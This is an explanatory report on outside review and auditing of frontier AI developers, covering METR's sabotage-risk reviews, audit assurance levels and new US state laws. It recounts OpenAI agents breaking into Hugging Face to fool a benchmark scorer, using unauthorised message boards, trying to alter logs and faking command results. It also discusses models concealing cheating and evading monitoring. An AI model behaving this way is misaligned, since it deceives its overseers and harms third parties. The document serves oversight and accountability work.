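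According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read both the unredacted report and the version intended for the public. They also read a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the tests behind the Claude 4 system card, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 was below one of the company's danger thresholds. The work took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October.

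Because METR had both versions, it could check the redactions, which ordinary readers can't do. Anthropic had removed small passages about how it filtered training data, how it trained its models and how the models differed between generations. METR confirmed that the public version marked every cut where it occurred, and it thought the reasons were fair. Only the cuts about differences between models mattered to METR's assessment. At METR's request, Anthropic summarised some of that material for the public.

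Anthropic first answered METR's checklist by saying that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. A large company may not know exactly what happened during training until someone prompts it to check. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's similar assurance for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR accepted without verifying.

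METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, to see whether they would give the same ones. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR had to take some other evidence on trust. For example, it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

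METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it found parts of Anthropic's argument overconfident. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that if training had made acting on a bad goal almost instinctive, a model might not need to reason about the goal in writing. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, and in either case its written reasoning would show very little.

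Anthropic had also trained the model against the cheating it caught, and pointed out that mentions of cheating in the reasoning fell at the same rate as cheating in the code. Anthropic argued that the mentions should have fallen faster if the model had been learning to conceal its cheating. METR didn't think this was obvious. Its remaining confidence came partly from experience with earlier models and partly from the limited abilities of Opus 4, and the second reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

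Anthropic changed its report in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed 3 and 9. Readers can't see the earlier drafts, so they don't know everything Anthropic corrected.

### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

METR solved that problem in its next review by publishing two versions. Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and a revised one on 3 March. METR (2026) published a review of each and recommended that readers use the first review, because it covers the report as METR originally received it. METR's second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), lists two significant issues and six minor ones that Anthropic's revisions resolved. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had mostly considered how dangerous goals might arise in reinforcement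 learning, the training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, although they might also arise at other stages.

METR again agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". However, it was uncertain about one of the report's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A review completed before the release would have lacked that evidence, so it would presumably have been less reassuring.

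METR also criticised Anthropic's evidence about how well Opus 4.6 could work on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that three of the 16 had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. The original answers were in Anthropic's published system card, so anyone could have found the discrepancy by reading both documents carefully.

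Other findings did depend on inside access. Anthropic told METR privately that a test of the model's ability to carry out secret side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less concerned about that ability but slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments. In several places METR withdrew or softened an objection because of something Anthropic had told it, but didn't always explain to readers why it was satisfied.

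### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR had assessed an argument when it reviewed Anthropic's reports, but it investigated an event after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

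OpenAI published its own report the same day. METR hadn't seen it beforehand and had no remit to confirm it, so neither report confirms the other's findings. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company used other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans for fixing the problems. METR could therefore establish a lot about the agents but very little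 about whether OpenAI had followed its safety process.

At first the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them more. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate without permission. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

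To find out how much was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 is large enough because, if 3% of messages had come from agents outside the set, the chance of finding all 100 would be $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so this check could not detect activity missing from both.

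The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

METR also found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned. The press had often described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but METR found that the agents could already generate those by then. The agents assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

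METR reported that the agents were instructed to use only one specified weakness in the target software and that they would fail the test if they used any other approach. OpenAI's account does not include the exact wording of the instructions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that companies can use unchanged or adapt, and that OpenAI did not respond when she asked about the omission.

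Several questions about the records remained open. Some agents had tried to alter the records of their own actions. METR found no successful attempt to rewrite a log afterwards but couldn't rule one out. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results, though the fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments. By 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until the next day.

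The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. METR noticed no lies but acknowledged that it might have missed some. It also couldn't question the internal model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

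### Payment, scope and control over the text

METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no fee for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to models and free usage. The other terms differed between reviews.

| Review | What the company provided | Who set the scope | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | Model access and answers to a checklist | METR appears to have chosen the risks | METR withheld some material; it spelled out OpenAI's rights in later evaluations |
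| Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | Documents, written answers and access to staff | Anthropic chose the subject; METR chose its questions | Review before publication; Anthropic changed nothing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Documents and written answers | Anthropic chose the subject; METR chose its questions | Redaction and a general veto; METR reworded one point |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Records, staff time and about $400,000 of API credits | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions | OpenAI could redact private information, but not the basic scope and terms |

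A company whose approval is required can delay a report by reviewing it slowly, even without a formal right to delay it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the company could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR says it wants future agreements to let companies make redactions but give them no general veto.

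OpenAI commented on a draft of the Hugging Face report, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators wrote that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their claims.

This probably limits METR's independence more than the free credits do, since those were used for analysis and gave METR no income. An evaluator that can only work by invitation has a reason to soften its wording, even if nobody asks it to. METR deserves credit for admitting this, because readers could not have detected it.

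OpenAI's control over redactions was also easier to see than usual. METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report to the company had included more than 100. METR paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase.

The agreement for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several developers, gave companies less control because they had no right to approve the industry-level text. METR still cautioned that this pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

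### How much access is enough

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sets out the developers' position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on how its members use outside assessors. The Forum lists three uses for them: confirming a company's own tests, testing its claims with different methods, and supplying expertise it lacks. It maintains that this work complements rather than replaces a company's internal safety process. The Forum says assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary", and developers should engage them at the times and depths most likely to give useful results.

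Some of this is justified, since details of safeguards or training could help attackers and rivals. The Forum also notes that few organisations can do such work securely and that no technical standards for it have been agreed. METR accepts part of the argument. It has called confidentiality checks by companies "very reasonable" and agreed with nearly all of Anthropic's redactions.

The disagreement is mainly about who decides what is necessary. In Anthropic's pilot, the mistaken answer about training pressure would probably have gone uncorrected if METR had received only the minimum, a completed checklist. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was too narrow. Both companies responded well when METR asked for more, but neither was required to.

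The other difficulty is lack of time. METR got access to an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and received OpenAI's most important assurances on 10 November. On 12 November OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the model it was testing and that it should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. The Hugging Face investigation was originally going to last two days. If it had, the investigators would have published an error. They had taken "PHASEONE" for the name of a stage in the agents' project, and learned only during the third visit that it was usually the name of an agent coordinating much of the work.

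The Forum writes that reviews work best with enough time for thorough analysis and discussion with the developer. It also concedes that documents describe how a safeguard is supposed to work, not how it works in practice. That concession weakens the case for giving assessors only the minimum.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, illustrates the danger. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents, and it counted the company's extensive internal monitoring as a good sign. But OpenAI's models had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since at least May, and in July the company took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

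This doesn't show that METR's findings about Sol were wrong, because its tests mainly measured ability and a different model led the attack. But METR's confidence in the monitoring depended largely on the incidents that OpenAI had found and shared. METR had warned that a pre-release evaluation can't establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because finding out would require deep access to internal systems.

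### Repeating a published evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum explains why it is hard to check an evaluation by running it again. The person repeating it may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are, can also change the results.

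METR's results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended heavily on the test settings. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes with its own software, but its preliminary estimate with OpenAI's Codex software was under an hour. Someone who repeated the test with Codex might therefore accuse METR of exaggerating, though both measurements could be right. The uncertainty range for the first estimate was 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so even a repeat test with METR's software could produce a result of four hours without contradicting it.

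The scoring rule can matter even more. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR calculated its time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. A reader with the score for each attempt could recalculate all three without using the model, but would need the model to test whether it would cheat as often again. METR believes the rate of cheating also depends on the prompts in its testing software and the exact wording of the tasks.

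Outsiders can rarely get the model that an evaluator tested. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards and access to its raw reasoning, and ordinary customers have neither. Companies also update and retire their models, and once a version is gone, nobody outside the company can test its published results. The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never public, and OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers could no longer use it. METR couldn't repeat some of its experiments from the first two visits on the full set of transcripts it received later.

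Evaluators don't need inside access to test models that anyone can download. METR evaluated DeepSeek's R1 and V3 without the company's involvement. Anyone who keeps a copy of those models can repeat such tests if they have suitable computers and the same tasks.

Readers can also check a forecast without access to the model. In November 2025, METR extrapolated the trend in OpenAI's models and got a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. In June 2026, its usual scoring put GPT-5.6 Sol below that, at about 11.3 hours. But the plausible range for that measurement was 5 to 40 hours, so the forecast may have been too low.

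## Independent audits: the proposed standard and the first mandates

METR worked under different access and publication terms in each of its reviews, so readers have to judge each time how much weight to give a favourable conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common standard, under which independent experts would use deep access to non-public information to verify AI companies' safety and security claims and assess their practices. The paper is the founding framework of AVERI, an institute launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Some of its co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which are obvious candidates to carry out such audits, so they know the work well but also have an interest in expanding it.

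### Beyond the released product

Besides its public chatbot, a company may run research models, previews for partners and internal tools with broader permissions than anything it sells. An accurate audit of one product can therefore give a wrong picture of the company, so Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the company as a whole. The Hugging Face attack supports their argument, since even a thorough audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the attack.

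A product can also change after an audit even if the model stays the same. The paper calls this configuration drift and lists possible causes, including changes to system prompts, filters, tools and the rules for routing questions to different models. An auditor who tests a model in a laboratory set-up learns little about the live product unless they confirm that the two match.

A full audit would cover the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and how. Large training runs use a lot of computing power, so an auditor who can account for all of it could discover models the company hasn't disclosed. The audit would consider the risks of misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

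### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how far to rely on an audit.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What a favourable result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a system, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents and interviews | The auditor found no glaring problem but took the company's statements largely on trust |
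| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, computing and decision records; interviews across departments | The company followed its policies in the areas sampled, assuming it wasn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and any document, process or relevant employee | Concealment is unlikely unless it was extremely sophisticated |
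| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Even a determined, well-funded attempt to cheat would probably have come to light |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those within three months of the best, and they thought it could be ready by mid-2026. The two highest levels weren't yet feasible, though AAL-4 might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

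The recommended minimum, AAL-1, is modest. An auditor at that level might report that three weeks of testing produced no sign that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. After an AAL-2 audit, the auditor might report having repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Only the AAL-2 result shows whether the company acts on its safety framework. According to the paper, an AAL-1 audit can't detect gaps between documentation and practice, so a company that ignored its framework might pass. Brundage and colleagues defend AAL-1 as a starting point that is still better than self-assessment.

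### Checking one promise in a safety framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), from the research organisation GovAI, covers a narrower kind of review, in which an outside party assesses whether a company follows its own framework. An adequacy review examines whether the framework and the way staff apply it are good enough to control the risks.

A company planning a compliance review must decide who will conduct it, which sources of information they may use, how they will assess compliance, what they may disclose, how a breach should affect development and deployment, and when to hold the review. The paper offers a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. A reviewer who reads only documents the company has selected costs little and puts few secrets at risk, but can't discover a record the company left out. An interview might reveal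 that the record exists, and a reviewer with permission to search the company's systems could find it.

OpenAI's promise about biology, described earlier, is a good test case. The company said it would not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A reviewer would need evidence on four points.

| What to establish | Documents | Interviews | What would point to a breach |
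|---|---|---|---|
| Which text applied | Dated versions of the framework; the release decision | Whoever maintains the framework | Staff relied on wording adopted after the decision |
| Whether the model was High | Test plan, raw results and the exact version tested | Staff who ran the tests | Results crossed the threshold but staff recorded a lower level |
| Whether safeguards came first | Safeguard tests, settings and server logs | Engineers who handled the launch | Customers used the model before the safeguards were on |
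| Who judged them sufficient | The Safety Advisory Group's advice; minutes of the decision | Members of the group, including any who disagreed | Nobody recorded a decision, or the record postdates the launch |

Suppose OpenAI's leaders approved the safeguards on a Tuesday, but the server logs contain requests from selected customers on the Monday before. If the framework counts a limited release as deployment, OpenAI broke its promise, even if the safeguards were excellent and nobody was harmed. If all the dates were in the required order, OpenAI complied even with weak safeguards, because the framework lets OpenAI decide what is sufficient. The reviewer would have to conduct an adequacy review to judge whether that decision was sound.

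Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference if the company refuses to hand over a record and has no adequate justification. They cite the international standard under which financial auditors qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, when they can't get enough evidence.

### Checking a system prompt from the inside

The same method would work for xAI's promise to publish every change to Grok's prompts. A reviewer would begin with the internal change log, which should contain the wording, author and approval of each edit. Deployment records would show which version went live, where and when. The reviewer would then check that xAI had published every version that reached users, and that each published version was live on the dates claimed.

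Some text may never be logged, so the reviewer would also need to spot-check live servers. At random times, the reviewer would capture the complete text just before it enters the model, after any upstream software has added to it. Comparing prompt files alone could miss such additions, as may have happened with Grok in July 2025. The captures should cover different countries, subscriptions and personas, and come from test accounts to avoid exposing users' conversations.

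Spot checks alone are a poor way to find a brief change. The July 2025 update was active for 16 hours, which is one forty-fifth of a 30-day month. If a reviewer makes $n$ checks at random times during that month, the chance that all of them miss the change is

$$\left(\frac{44}{45}\right)^n.$$

Thirty checks, or one a day on average, would miss it about half the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 134 checks. A single look at a complete log would reveal it, so spot checks are mainly useful for testing whether the log is complete.

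The reviewer should also test the approval process that somebody bypassed in May 2025. An engineer could try to deploy a harmless edit without approval while the reviewer watched. If the edit went through, the written policy would offer little assurance. No AI company appears to have published such an audit of its system prompts.

### Illinois and California

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require such audits. Its law, SB 315, otherwise closely follows California's SB 53. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually. The law also has rules on auditors' access and on keeping, reporting and publishing the results, according to the official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

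Most of SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, and no company has yet had to commission an audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay gives developers time to build their compliance programmes. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum penalty for a first violation is about the same as the lowest price Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit, so a company would save little or nothing by refusing the audit.

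California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither bill matches the Illinois mandate. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes its framework as voluntary.

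SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify the verification organisations, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The Illinois audit duty begins on the same day as that deadline. California's certificates could help Illinois companies find a qualified auditor, but they may arrive too late for planning the first audits.

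### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that those controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the agreement isn't legally enforceable and that representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended without signing.

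The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The evaluators report to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires a company to publish anything. A signatory could therefore meet its commitments without outsiders learning what the evaluator found. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write standards, but they don't appear to have published any.

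In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of federal officials. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report should appear around the start of February 2027.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The accord came two and a half weeks after a more ambitious pledge. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that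 this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking for the right to approve whole reports.

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

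These terms are much better than those of METR's earlier reviews. In some respects they go beyond AAL-2, though the ban on seeing model architecture rules out AAL-3. METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic's lowest tier includes SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in an intermediate tier do not.

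By 5 November METR had published reviews of two other parts of the August report, on misalignment and automated research. It was already reviewing Anthropic's reports before it had the new access, so these reviews alone don't show that the access makes a difference. A published finding that Anthropic disliked and couldn't remove would be better evidence.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors on 16 November, the day California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems. OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the White House accord.

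In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will investigate misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. As thezvi points out, none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, as a compliance review would.

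Access to staff is also limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

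Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also keep Apollo from publishing insiders' accounts like those about the superalignment team's computing power.

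Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*) that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But interviews are a poor source of evidence if employees think that speaking candidly could get them fired.

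A pilot at OpenAI last summer had stricter publication terms. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to look for weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions improves on those terms.

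### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason not to upset it. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and Anthropic is paying for Faculty's work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

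Companies also pay for their own financial audits, so payment alone needn't disqualify an auditor. But in the United States, financial auditors can't have close business relationships with the companies they audit, and since 2002 a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has inspected their work. AI evaluators have no such overseer. Brundage and colleagues propose creating one that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

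METR avoids the problem by taking no fee for its risk assessments. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, so at least one organisation can get independent funding. But it still needs companies to give it access. A law like the one in Illinois helps by requiring companies to admit an auditor, but as long as companies can choose which one, lenient auditors may get more work.

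### Too few people, and an immature science

Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs disagreed in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, objecting that banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice.

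Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation, specialist subcontractors and more automation to ease the shortage of auditors. Automation can introduce errors, as METR found when its AI agents misread parts of the Hugging Face records. Cost is less of an obstacle, since a $1 million audit is a small expense for any company large enough to be covered by the Illinois law.

Training more auditors won't help much if their tests are unreliable. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that groups of interacting agents are harder still. This is a serious objection to audits that declare a model safe, but it has less force against compliance reviews, because checking whether approval came before launch doesn't require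 knowing how to evaluate the model.

### Trade secrets and box-ticking

Companies fear that evaluators could carry valuable information to rivals. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Watching the teams might protect secrets, but it would also discourage staff from speaking freely. Brundage and colleagues prefer arrangements that companies already use in mergers, where a small team sees confidential material under strict rules. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full audit report, and the public would get a redacted version.

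Readers of company accounts also see the auditor's opinion but not the working papers behind it. They have some reason to trust it, because the auditor applied published standards and the PCAOB can inspect the papers. Readers of a redacted AI audit today can rely only on the evaluator's assurance that the missing parts don't matter.

An audit can also be reduced to collecting the right documents. The Illinois duty is particularly open to this because it concerns compliance with the company's own framework, so a company with a vague framework may pass more easily than one that made precise commitments. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own tests and criteria instead of only confirming the company's, and to keep those tests hidden so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

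Financial auditors have long distinguished between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions wouldn't count an AAL-1 assessment as an audit. Financial auditors examine a period that has ended, whereas an AI company can change a system prompt the day after the auditor signs. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Safety culture might need a thorough review once or twice a year, each new release would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor parts that change quickly, such as prompts.
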